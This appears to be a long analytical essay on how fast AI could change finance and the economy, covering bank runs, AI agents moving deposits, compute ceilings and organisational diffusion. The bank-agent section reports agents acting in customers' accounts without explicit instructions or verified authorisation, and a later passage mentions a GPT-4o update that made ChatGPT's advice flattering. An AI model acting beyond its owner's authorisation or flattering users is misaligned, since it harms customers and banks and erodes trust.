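Silicon Valley Bank lost almost as large a share of its deposits in one day as Continental Illinois lost in ten days in 1984. Rose thinks technology explains only part of the difference. Large companies have been able to send automated electronic withdrawals since the late 1970s, and an official at the US deposit insurer described the 1984 run as "lightning fast". Online banking and smartphones probably let households and small businesses withdraw a few hours, or a day or two, sooner. The records contain little evidence that slow equipment delayed the big depositors of 1984 or 2008 by several days.

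Rose puts more weight on how closely the depositors were connected. Silicon Valley Bank's start-up depositors shared investors, who reportedly advised them to withdraw, and they messaged one another during the run. Many of Signature's customers were cryptocurrency firms that used the bank to pay each other instantly. Continental's corporate depositors came from many different industries and had fewer such ties.

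The run at Signature consisted of only 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million each. If 1,600 different customers made them, a limit of one transfer a day per customer would not have blocked any of them. Some customers may have made several, since the 60 largest depositors held 40 per cent of the deposits. But they could have complied with the limit by combining their withdrawals into one transfer, much as programmers under a limit on pull requests could combine their changes.

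### Who ran in 2023

The bank runs of March 2023 were fast, and large depositors, rather than ordinary savers, appear to have led them. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used confidential records of payments between banks to identify 22 banks whose net outflows between 9 and 14 March were more than five standard deviations above normal, although only two banks failed. The same researchers' post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023* (2024), reports that the value of outgoing transfers at these banks more than tripled on the days of the runs. The average transfer was more than three times its expected size, which indicates that the depositors moving money were large.

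Retail customers seem to have taken little part in the runs. Cipriani and colleagues found no unusual activity in the payment system that handles wages, bills and other smaller transfers. The records do not identify customers, so they inferred who ran from the size and type of payments, and their retail data cover about 60 per cent of that system's value. They cannot rule out that households would have joined the runs later if the government had not guaranteed all deposits at the two failed banks on Sunday 12 March. Larger depositors still ran on 19 banks the next day.

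In terms of the product formula, these runs involved a modest number of operators and very large approvals. A cap on each person's pace would not reliably prevent such runs, because a few hundred finance directors can bring down a bank by approving one transfer each.

The study also supports Diamond's point about public signals. About 82 per cent of the banks that suffered runs had publicly traded shares, compared with 37 per cent of the others. On Friday 10 March, money left the affected banks mostly after regulators announced that Silicon Valley Bank had failed. Weak finances mattered too. On average, the affected banks had less capital, less cash and more uninsured deposits. But many banks with worse figures had no run, so a regulator could not have predicted from balance sheets alone which banks would suffer runs.

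Some of the signal spread through social media. Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, found that banks with high exposure to Twitter before the crisis lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run. Those that also had the usual weaknesses, such as uninsured deposits, lost more deposits that quarter. A burst of tweets about a bank predicted a fall in its shares over the following hours. Attention to the tweets affected the risk, particularly when users retweeted them widely, but negative wording did not. This fits the theory well, because a retweet shows readers that other people have seen the same post.

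However, share prices are an imperfect measure of what depositors do. According to Cipriani and colleagues, only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20 per cent suffered a run. The Twitter study's evidence on deposits is therefore more relevant than its headline figure.

Ordinary savers do respond to easier banking, but more slowly. Koont, Santos and Zingales (2024), in *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"*, estimated that when the Fed raises interest rates by 4.25 percentage points, about as much as it did in 2022, deposit growth falls by 7.2 per cent at banks without digital services and by 10.6 to 16.6 per cent at banks with them, depending on the definition of a digital bank. They call these outflows "walks" because customers are moving gradually to better rates, not fleeing a failing bank.

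Koont and colleagues tested whether digital banks make customers quicker to move their money or just attract customers who already were. They used the banks operating in each county in 2009, before mobile banking spread, to predict where digital banks would later be common. Those counties lost more deposits overall when rates rose, which suggests that the technology changed how people behave and didn't just sort them between banks.

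### GameStop, January 2021

Small investors played a larger part in the surge in shares of GameStop, an American chain of video game shops. Many hedge funds had sold the shares short, meaning that they had borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Fortune (2021) reports that short positions had hovered around 100 per cent of the company's shares throughout 2020. If the price rises, short sellers lose money and may have to buy shares to close their positions, which pushes the price higher. Users of the discussion site Reddit encouraged one another to buy.

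In October 2021, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, published a report on the surge in GameStop trading. The number of accounts trading GameStop each day rose from under 10,000 at the start of January to almost 900,000 late in the month, according to Fox Business' *SEC says GameStop meme stock frenzy fueled by ‘investor sentiment’*. The share price rose about 2,700 per cent from its low on 8 January to its high on 28 January. By S&P Global's figures, the shares ended 2020 at $18.84, closed at $325 on 29 January and fell to $90 in the first two trading days of February.

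The number of accounts grew 90-fold in under four weeks, from 10,000 to 900,000. A cap of one trade per account per day would have held the original accounts to 10,000 trades a day, but it would still have let all 900,000 accounts trade daily. Most of these people were probably trading small amounts. At Robinhood, a trading app where many first-time investors opened accounts, the median account held less than $240 that month and the average about $5,000, according to a staff memorandum for the House Financial Services Committee.

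Those small balances don't show how much of the price rise small investors caused. Institutions, including several hedge funds, also bought shares, according to Michelle Price's report on the SEC's findings. The SEC staff did not think short sellers drove most of the surge, because purchases to close short positions were a small fraction of all buying and the price stayed high after their direct effect would have faded. The staff concluded that positive sentiment kept the price up for weeks. The SEC (2021) also listed frequent Reddit mentions and heavy media coverage among the features of the episode, so the signal was at least as public as the one in March 2023.

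A financial requirement unrelated to anyone's working speed slowed the surge. Clearing houses, which guarantee that trades go through, demanded more money from brokers as security against losses, and some brokers responded by restricting purchases.

### AI agents in customers' bank accounts

AI assistants that can move money would let people act on such signals without opening an app. On 16 November 2026, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that major banks were already reporting attempts by software agents to act inside retail customers' accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026). The banks cannot always verify an agent's identity, confirm that the customer authorised it, or tell whether it is doing what the customer asked. Barr did not say how many accounts were affected.

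According to *AI智能体闯进银行，美国大行开始准备“灾后预案”* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's retelling of an Axios report, JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley are rushing to write new procedures for AI agents. Some agents act without an explicit instruction, and some phone the bank's call centre on a customer's behalf. In June, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reported two industry leaders' view that fraud and identity checks were never built for software acting as the customer. Neither report describes a bank that lost a large share of its deposits because of agents.

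In his speech, Barr describes a scenario in which agents could watch for signs of instability or better interest rates and move deposits so fast that a bank run develops in minutes, leaving banks and regulators little time to intervene. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Barr was also concerned about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data. Agents with the same model might all react the same way to a piece of news.

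Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned of a slower danger in September 2026. According to 金融界's *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026), he pointed out that the average American current account pays 0.1 per cent interest, while other accounts pay 3.3 to 5 per cent. If every household used an assistant such as Meta's Muse to get the best return, banks could lose much of the low-interest money they lend out.

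*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia are obstacles to such runs happening soon. Inertia is a strong argument for now, since people have left money in accounts paying 0.1 per cent for years when they could have moved it by phone. The argument weakens if people use agents, because an agent's main benefit is that it saves the customer the effort. The customer would still have to set up the agent and trust it with the account, but only once.

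American regulators faced a similar problem with deposit brokers, who place other people's money with banks and move it when they find a better rate. The law restricts the banks, which can easily identify brokered deposits. An AI agent can do the same job from inside the customer's own account, where the bank may not be able to tell the agent's choices from the customer's.

### Simulated depositors

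Researchers have no real run by AI agents to study, so they have simulated them. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of AI in the same environment. Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which action brings the highest reward, coordinated well but were prone to behaviour resembling a bank run. Large language models, which reason from the situation described to them, were less prone to runs, but their choices varied and were hard to predict.

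That variety is surprising, given how similar language models' answers are in other studies. It may arise because, near a tipping point, a small difference in reasoning is enough to change a decision from "stay" to "withdraw". Varied decisions make a run less likely, but they also make it harder for a bank to know how much cash to hold.

Two other simulations depend heavily on what the researchers tell the models. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), each model plays one depositor. The researchers tell it that it faces a possible bank run and that its deposit is above the $250,000 insurance limit. They also show it the bank's cash, a score for how likely the bank is to fail, and posts by neighbouring depositors. The bank-run game in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) has 15 depositors who decide in each round whether to withdraw everything or stay. In some versions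 they can make binding commitments, which could give the others a reason to stay.

Both sets of instructions ask the model to simulate a depositor's behaviour, so the results depend partly on what it has learned about how people act in bank runs, which probably appear many times in its training data. A customer's agent would have a different instruction, such as to keep the savings safe or find the best rate, and might not be told about a run. Simulations like these are useful for comparing remedies, but they can't show how likely a run by real agents is. An experiment closer to Barr's scenario would give commercial assistants control of test accounts, show them ambiguous news about a bank, and count how many moved the money and how quickly.

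### What made these events fast

The 2023 bank runs and the GameStop surge shared three features: a signal everyone could see, a way to act on it in one step, and a reward for acting before others. Mass use of AI has these features to very different degrees.

A chatbot can give millions of people the same answer, but it does so privately. Someone who asks whether their bank is safe and gets a worrying reply does not know how many others got the same one. Diamond's theory suggests that such a reply is less likely to start a run than a headline or a widely shared tweet, because depositors join a run when they expect others to withdraw their money. This protection would weaken if people came to assume that everyone asks the same assistant, or if a newspaper reported its answers.

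Agents change the execution of a run most. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew a quarter of its deposits in a day, even though they had to decide on each transfer themselves. An agent with standing permission could move the money within minutes without a decision from its owner that day, so a cap on approvals would not slow it.

Requiring the customer's own approval for every transfer might stretch a bank run from minutes to a day, though it would not prevent one. When depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, the night after the first withdrawals gave supervisors time to learn that another $100 billion was about to leave, and they closed the bank before it did. The following weekend gave the government time to guarantee deposits. This is the most plausible safety argument for such a rule, but the benefit is a few hours for the authorities and depends on customers not approving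 every request by reflex.

A bank run differs from a slower "walk" because depositors gain by leaving before others. Suppose an agent finds a saver with $10,000 in an insured account at 0.1 per cent and a safe alternative at 4 per cent. Each day's delay costs about $1.07, and the saver loses nothing extra if a million others move first. Many such savers could drain a bank's cheap funding over months, as Slok fears, but they have no reason to hurry. An uninsured depositor who suspects that the bank may fail could lose far more than a day's interest by waiting until tomorrow.

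Most everyday uses of AI, such as writing a complaint with a chatbot, give people no reward for acting before others. Patent applications are an exception, because most countries give the patent to whoever files first. An inventor who knows that rivals can now draft an application in an afternoon has a good reason to file soon, though the sudden jump in applications to the Japan Patent Office in December 2025 may have had other causes.

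## Computing capacity as a ceiling on total AI activity

Computing capacity limits total AI activity because every chatbot answer and every step an agent takes runs on chips that need power. The number of users, how often they approve work and the size of each approval can grow separately, but all the resulting work runs on the same finite stock of chips.

### How many tokens the chips can produce

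The limit comes from a division:

total tokens per second ≤ usable inference compute ÷ compute per token

Usable inference compute is the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the share of their time spent answering users. Compute per token is the computation needed to produce one token of output, including reading the request.

This example uses estimates by Epoch AI. Suppose every user talks to Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, running on Nvidia's GB200 chips, which data centres install in racks of 72. For each request, the model reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000.

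| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 27,000 (1.9 million chips) | Epoch AI's estimate of sales to the end of 2025 |
| Rack time per request at full rated speed | 1.5 thousandths of a second | Epoch AI's calculation |
| Share of rated speed reached | 60% | Implied by Epoch AI's comparison with 111 test runs |
| Share of time spent on users' requests | 50% | Invented for the example |

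At full rated speed, a rack generates 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 667,000 a second. At 60 per cent of that speed, it generates 400,000 a second, so 27,000 racks generate 10.8 billion a second. If the racks spend half their time on users' requests, the ceiling is 5.4 billion tokens a second, or about 467 trillion a day. That is about 58,000 tokens a day for every person alive.

People typing messages would find it hard to reach this ceiling. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the 2.5 billion messages a day people sent ChatGPT in mid-2025 would use about half of one per cent of it. If all eight billion people sent 50 messages a day, the most the cap considered earlier would permit, they would use 86 per cent. The example also leaves out most of the world's computing power, since GB200s and the newer GB300s together make up only about 40 per cent of it.

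Agents can get much closer to the ceiling because they read far more text for each token they write. Assuming all GB200 and GB300 racks run full time, the ceiling depends on the length of the request.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Most tokens the chips can write a second | Most they can read and write a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 (typical of coding agents) | 6 billion | 156 billion |
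| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

Software engineers alone could use up much of this capacity. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which Epoch AI calculates would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. About 14 million engineers worldwide use AI every day. If they all used that many tokens, they would need 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could supply that if each request had 25,000 input tokens, but not if it had 128,000.

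The ceiling also assumes that the provider keeps its racks busy. To write the next token for its users, a rack has to read the whole model, about 500 gigabytes, from memory. This takes just under a thousandth of a second, whether the rack is serving one user or several hundred. In ideal conditions, a rack writes about 1,150 tokens a second for a single user and about 667,000 in total for 870 users.

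### How fast the ceiling rises

The ceiling rises when companies install more chips and when each token needs less computing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

The capacity to run agents is growing faster than raw computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the first had grown 4.6-fold in a year and the second 2.6-fold. The newer chips therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of raw computing power. Raw computing power counts only arithmetic, but an agent's speed also depends on how quickly chips move data from memory and between one another, and newer chips have improved more at this than at arithmetic.

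Better software raises the ceiling without new hardware. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. This increases a rack's total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Smaller models also keep catching up with larger ones. Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If costs fell at the slowest of those rates and spending on inference grew by 70 per cent a year, about as fast as the largest cloud companies' investment has grown, each year's spending would buy about 15 times as many answers of the same quality as the year before (1.7 × 9).

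Demand seems to be growing faster than the supply of computing for any given size of model. By May 2026, Google's token total and an estimate of the world's total had both been rising about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI calculated that capacity at a fixed model size was growing 3.4-fold a year. Not all forecasters expect this to last. Amir reported a forecast of 317 billion tokens a second by 2030, up from about 5 billion in November 2026, or roughly 2.8-fold growth a year over four years. That is close to the growth in chips and far below the recent growth in tokens.

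### Whether the ceiling binds now

Several times in 2026, providers turned away customers who were willing to pay, so computing capacity was limiting AI use, at least for those customers.

In June, Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not provide as much computing capacity as Meta wanted. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) relays this from a Financial Times report and adds that other Google clients faced limits too. In July, Microsoft executives described a shortage so severe that the company served its own assistant, Copilot, before customers of its cloud business, Azure, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company had sold most of its large blocks of committed cloud capacity through 2027 and already allocated part of 2028. *AWS Capacity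 Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon keeps some capacity for customers who rent by the hour, but that some of them have struggled to get even ordinary machines.

The hourly cost of renting a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, also rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The supply of chips was growing quickly at the time, so demand must have grown even faster.

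Chip makers cannot quickly close the gap between supply and demand. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) attributes this to shortages of memory and of packaging, the step in which manufacturers join processors and memory into one unit. Duprey's *Rise of the Machines* (2026), published on the investment site 24/7 Wall St., reports that Nvidia told investors in August it had supply for about 70 per cent of the demand it expected.

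Some of this evidence comes from companies with a reason to describe their products as scarce, and customers may leave some of the capacity they reserve idle. Higher prices and Google's refusal to sell more to a paying client are stronger evidence.

The shortages are hard to reconcile with the calculated ceiling. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that the world was processing about 5 billion tokens a second, while the GB200 and GB300 racks alone could process at least 65 billion. Published token totals are unreliable, but errors in them probably don't explain a 13-fold gap. Chips spend much of their time on work other than answering users, and providers need spare capacity for their busiest hours. The leading companies' models also probably need more computing per token than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model that spring, was significantly larger than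 Kimi K2.6.

Ordinary users experience the shortage as usage limits. Anthropic lowered its quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at quieter times. Such per-person quotas can also limit total use, because the company can lower them when more people arrive. If a provider can serve a trillion tokens in its busiest hour, it can give ten million users 100,000 each, but twenty million only 50,000 each. arXiv's limit stays at two papers a month however many authors submit, so total submissions can still grow.

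Computing capacity limits only some users of AI agents. At Anthropic, agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person, so more chips would have done little to speed up those sessions. But for a company that runs thousands of agents unattended, chips may be the only limit.

### How companies divide the chips

Companies use the same data centres to train models, run research experiments, answer customers and choose which adverts and posts people see. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101. What a Gigawatt of Data Center Buys*, explains that training a model and running it are both essentially the same matrix arithmetic, repeated on an enormous scale. A company that runs short of computing capacity for one use can therefore move chips from another.

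Less AI compute goes to answering users than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest goes to recommendation systems, smaller developers and models for images, biology and robotics. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* summarises media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither inference nor training runs, so research experiments were the most likely main use.

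A shortage of computing capacity can move work elsewhere without stopping it. Meta, which had used Gemini to find harmful posts and scams, has been shifting such work to its own model, Muse Spark, and has told its staff to use tokens more efficiently. If shortages get worse, Epoch AI expects providers to charge more for their largest models. Those models would then go to the most valuable uses, such as coding, and everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones.

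A laboratory that runs short of chips can also cut its customers' quotas to keep its own research going, which would slow adoption across society but not the loop of AI improving AI. Internal demand is rising. Epoch AI reported that by October 2026, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. But laboratories cannot cut quotas too far, because customers' payments help to pay for the chips.

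The leading laboratories have also increased their computing power faster than the total supply has grown, by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre built by its competitor xAI. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their computing power each year while the total triples. They would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. From then on, their computing power could grow little faster than the chip industry does.

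### How many of the tokens agents use

Duprey cites data from the routing service OpenRouter showing that agents' use rose from about 0.51 trillion tokens in February 2026 to 7.3 trillion in August, while human use grew 2.8-fold to 1.4 trillion. Agents' share of tokens went from about half to 84 per cent.

The article also says that agents use about 15 times as many tokens per request as people do. Together, these figures imply that agents made only about a quarter of the requests in August. Counting requests would make agents look like a minority of the activity, although they accounted for most of the tokens.

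This is weak evidence about the world as a whole. OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers, who use agents far more than most people do, and it does not handle traffic from ChatGPT or the Gemini app. The totals may also cover only some of OpenRouter's traffic. If they are daily figures, they add up to 8.7 trillion tokens, less than half of the nearly 20 trillion a day that OpenRouter was reportedly handling in early September. The direction is more believable than the exact share, since token totals from China and Google have also grown much faster than the number of users.

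Agents' share of computing is probably smaller than their share of tokens, because much of what they read is stored text, which takes less computing to process. In calculating what Apple's engineers could buy, Epoch AI assumed that 80 per cent of the text read was stored.

### Why a ceiling on tokens is not a ceiling on change

A token's effect on the world depends little on the computing needed to produce it. At Moonshot's price for Kimi K2.6, about $4 per million output tokens, a 500-token answer that could persuade a finance director to move a company's deposits out of a bank costs a fifth of a cent. A billion tokens of code for a program that nobody uses would cost $4,000. OpenAI's accidental update to GPT-4o changed the advice ChatGPT gave without necessarily using more computing, because a flattering answer can be as short as a frank one.

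Research also does not speed up in proportion to computing, because extra researchers help only as far as they can divide the work. Trammell thinks a shortage of people and equipment has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing the work, but this could change if the number of automated researchers grows very quickly. In that case, a laboratory might double the tokens it uses and learn little more.

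Some AI use takes place outside data centres. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card lag behind the leading models by a year or less on several measures. Someone with a good gaming computer can download one and run it all day without a subscription or quota. A home computer produces far fewer tokens than a data-centre rack, so this adds little to the world total, but it lets people use last year's leading capabilities regardless of the supply of data-centre chips.

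Software improvements can raise the limit without anyone outside the provider noticing. Suppose a government counted 27,000 racks in January and the same number in December. If the provider had adopted speculative decoding in between, the racks could produce up to twice as many tokens. Moving users to a smaller model of the same quality could increase output several-fold again. Both counts would be correct, but they would not measure the increase.

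### Why chips are easier to count than approvals

Chips are by far the easiest part of AI activity to measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the world's stock of AI chips from company accounts, analysts' estimates and media reports. It counts them in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. By contrast, the earlier estimates of how much work people approve with ChatGPT differed 30-fold, and no available record can narrow that range.

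Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running, because data centres take time to install them. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. A chip's rated speed also overstates what it achieves in use, as the GB200 example showed. And the number of chips a company has doesn't indicate whether it uses them to answer customers, train a model or place adverts.

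The chips also have few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia designed the chips that supply more than 60 per cent of it, and customs records help show where those chips went. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A regulator could start measuring most of the world's computing capacity by asking the five companies, whereas counting people's approvals would require tracking more than a billion users.

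Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. All AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the electricity use of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Parekh estimates that a data centre costs about $50 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI took two years to expand from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

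AI data centres are being built quickly by the standards of heavy industry. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But a change in how people use AI can spread much faster because it needs no building work, as with OpenRouter's 20-fold growth in the first eight months of 2026. The supply of chips and power is also easier to predict than use. Amazon's customers have already reserved some of its capacity for 2028, so part of that year's supply is known now, but nobody can say how many approvals people will make next month.

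## Organisational change as the limit on economic impact

Chips and approvals determine how much AI work people can request and accept, but an economy produces more only if firms can use that work. An insurer whose staff use AI to draft claim letters in seconds still pays claims at the old speed if each claim waits a week for an assessor's visit. Many economists therefore expect AI to change the economy only as fast as firms reorganise, no matter how many people use it.

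The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades. They distinguish four stages, in which researchers invent AI methods, developers build products, people and firms adopt those products, and organisations and institutions change how they work to make full use of them. They call the last stage diffusion. Faster progress at one stage does not automatically speed up the next. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are evidence of adoption, but most of the economic gain depends on diffusion.

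Narayanan and Kapoor argue that diffusion has its own speed limits. Where mistakes are costly, organisations have good reason to test a system before they rely on it. One of their examples is hospital software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases and sent doctors many false alarms. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, economic change can stay moderate even without a cap on anyone's approvals. In the product formula, the share of approved work that takes effect, *e*, would fall as people approved more.

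### What factories had to change before electricity paid off

The economic historian Paul David described a precedent in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. In a typical factory, one steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shaft. This saved some fuel but did not change how the work was done.

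The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand in rows under a shaft, so managers could arrange them in the order of the work. Buildings could be lighter and have a single storey, and repairing one machine did not stop the others. But owners had to redesign the factory to get these benefits, and few wanted to scrap a plant that still worked. Electricity did not supply half of factories' mechanical power until around 1920. David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

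Before a new technology raises output, firms need to spend on new processes, skills, software and organisation, which economists call complementary investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in 2021 how this spending distorts official statistics. Suppose that 100 workers each make one unit a day, and the firm assigns ten of them to redesign its processes for a year. Output falls to 90 units a day, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The redesign is valuable, but statisticians don't count it as output because the firm doesn't sell it. The next year, all 100 workers use the improved process and make 130 units a day. Measured productivity rises by 44 per cent, although the process is only 30 per cent better than the original.

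"The Productivity J-Curve" takes its name from the shape of a graph on which productivity first dips and then climbs. It estimates that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than in the official figures, once the hidden investment that went with computers and software is counted.

Supporters of the J-curve could also use it to explain away any disappointing figure by saying that the rise has not started yet. To test the claim, researchers need direct evidence that firms are making the investment.

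### Weak links in a process

Suppose a law firm spends 100 hours on each contract, 40 on drafting and 60 on meeting the client, checking and negotiating. If AI reduces drafting time to zero and nothing else changes, each contract takes 60 hours, and the same staff can complete about 1.67 times as many (100/60). This is Amdahl's law applied to a firm. Economists call the remaining steps weak links, because they limit output however fast the other steps become.

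Reaching even 1.67 requires the firm to reorganise. If the people who drafted the contracts cannot negotiate, output stays the same because the negotiators finish no more contracts than before. The firm reaches 1.67 only if it retrains the drafters or hires negotiators in their place.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this effect in software, where every step from writing code to publishing a product leaves a record. Their paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public data from the code-sharing site GitHub with Microsoft's records of AI use by more than 100,000 developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many current non-adopters probably used AI privately, which would have made them a misleading comparison. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

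The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that finish a task on their own. The table shows how much developers produced after adopting all three, compared with what they would have produced without them.

| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
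| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, so a release now takes more than twice as many commits. If a commit counts as an approval, this is the fall in *e* that Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts.

Demirer and colleagues estimated how well extra AI output can make up for a lack of human effort at the next step. Their estimate of this elasticity of substitution is 0.25, on a scale where 0 means not at all. As a simplified example, suppose that drafting has a weight of 40 per cent in the law firm's output, that human effort on the other steps stays fixed, and that AI multiplies the amount of drafting by *x*. With an elasticity of 0.25, output becomes

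(0.4 × *x*⁻³ + 0.6)^(−1/3)

times its original level. Doubling the drafting raises output by 15 per cent, and unlimited drafting raises it by only 19 per cent. Most of the gain arrives early, and better drafting tools then add almost nothing until people speed up the other steps.

The last step is finding users. Demirer and colleagues tracked new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new programs has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all in SourceForge. But total use of new programs in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of them never reaches a modest audience. The extra programs may be of poor quality, or people may need time to find them.

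These results do not cover programs that firms build for their own staff, which may be where AI helps most. The gains also kept growing despite the weak links. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, and all three generations together raised them by 30 per cent. A 30 per cent rise across the whole economy would equal about 12 years of American productivity growth at its current rate.

### Danish workers after two years of chatbots

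*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the largest study of the wider labour market, found extensive reorganisation but average effects on earnings and hours close to zero. It surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots should help most, including accounting, teaching and software development. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, and the study compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after ChatGPT appeared. The data ruled out average effects larger than 2 per cent, even among people who used chatbots daily.

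The survey also provides evidence of the investment that the J-curve depends on. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had used one for work, and 7 per cent did so every day. Where employers encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and trained staff, 93 per cent had used one and 28 per cent did so daily. About 17 per cent of users at workplaces with such initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Of the users who saved time, 85 per cent spent it on other parts of their job.

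*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the first version of the study, published in 2025, ruled out average effects above 1 per cent, according to FlowingData (2025), which reproduced an Ars Technica report. The revision doubled that bound and changed the emphasis from small effects to hidden reorganisation. It also found that adopters were more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did had seen their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but they were too few to affect the average.

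Pay and hours are an indirect measure of change. Firms could produce much more and keep the gain as profit, and the researchers could not check this because their data on company accounts ended in 2022. The study's records also stop before agents that work through long tasks came into wide use. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can miss a gain that everyone in an occupation shares. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) compared whole occupations in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* and found that earnings rose in those most exposed to AI. The Danish result is therefore good evidence that chatbots changed daily work before they changed pay, but weak evidence that output stayed the same.

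### Interviews at 58 companies

More recent evidence comes from companies that use agents as well as chatbots. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude and almost 300 examples of AI use. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Some companies put one person in charge of a whole process, and others moved staff to steps that models could not do. Tools that fitted into the existing routine, such as those that help with presentations, usually brought little value, according to AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026).

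Interviewees mentioned having too much AI output to check 49 times, resistance from staff 43 times, and the need for expert review and testing 42 times. They mentioned regulation only four times. About 55 per cent of the AI uses raised output or quality, while 19 per cent had not yet brought any business value. In about a quarter of those without value, checking took up all the time AI had saved. Human approval is thus one of the weak links inside firms, as the studies of code review also suggested.

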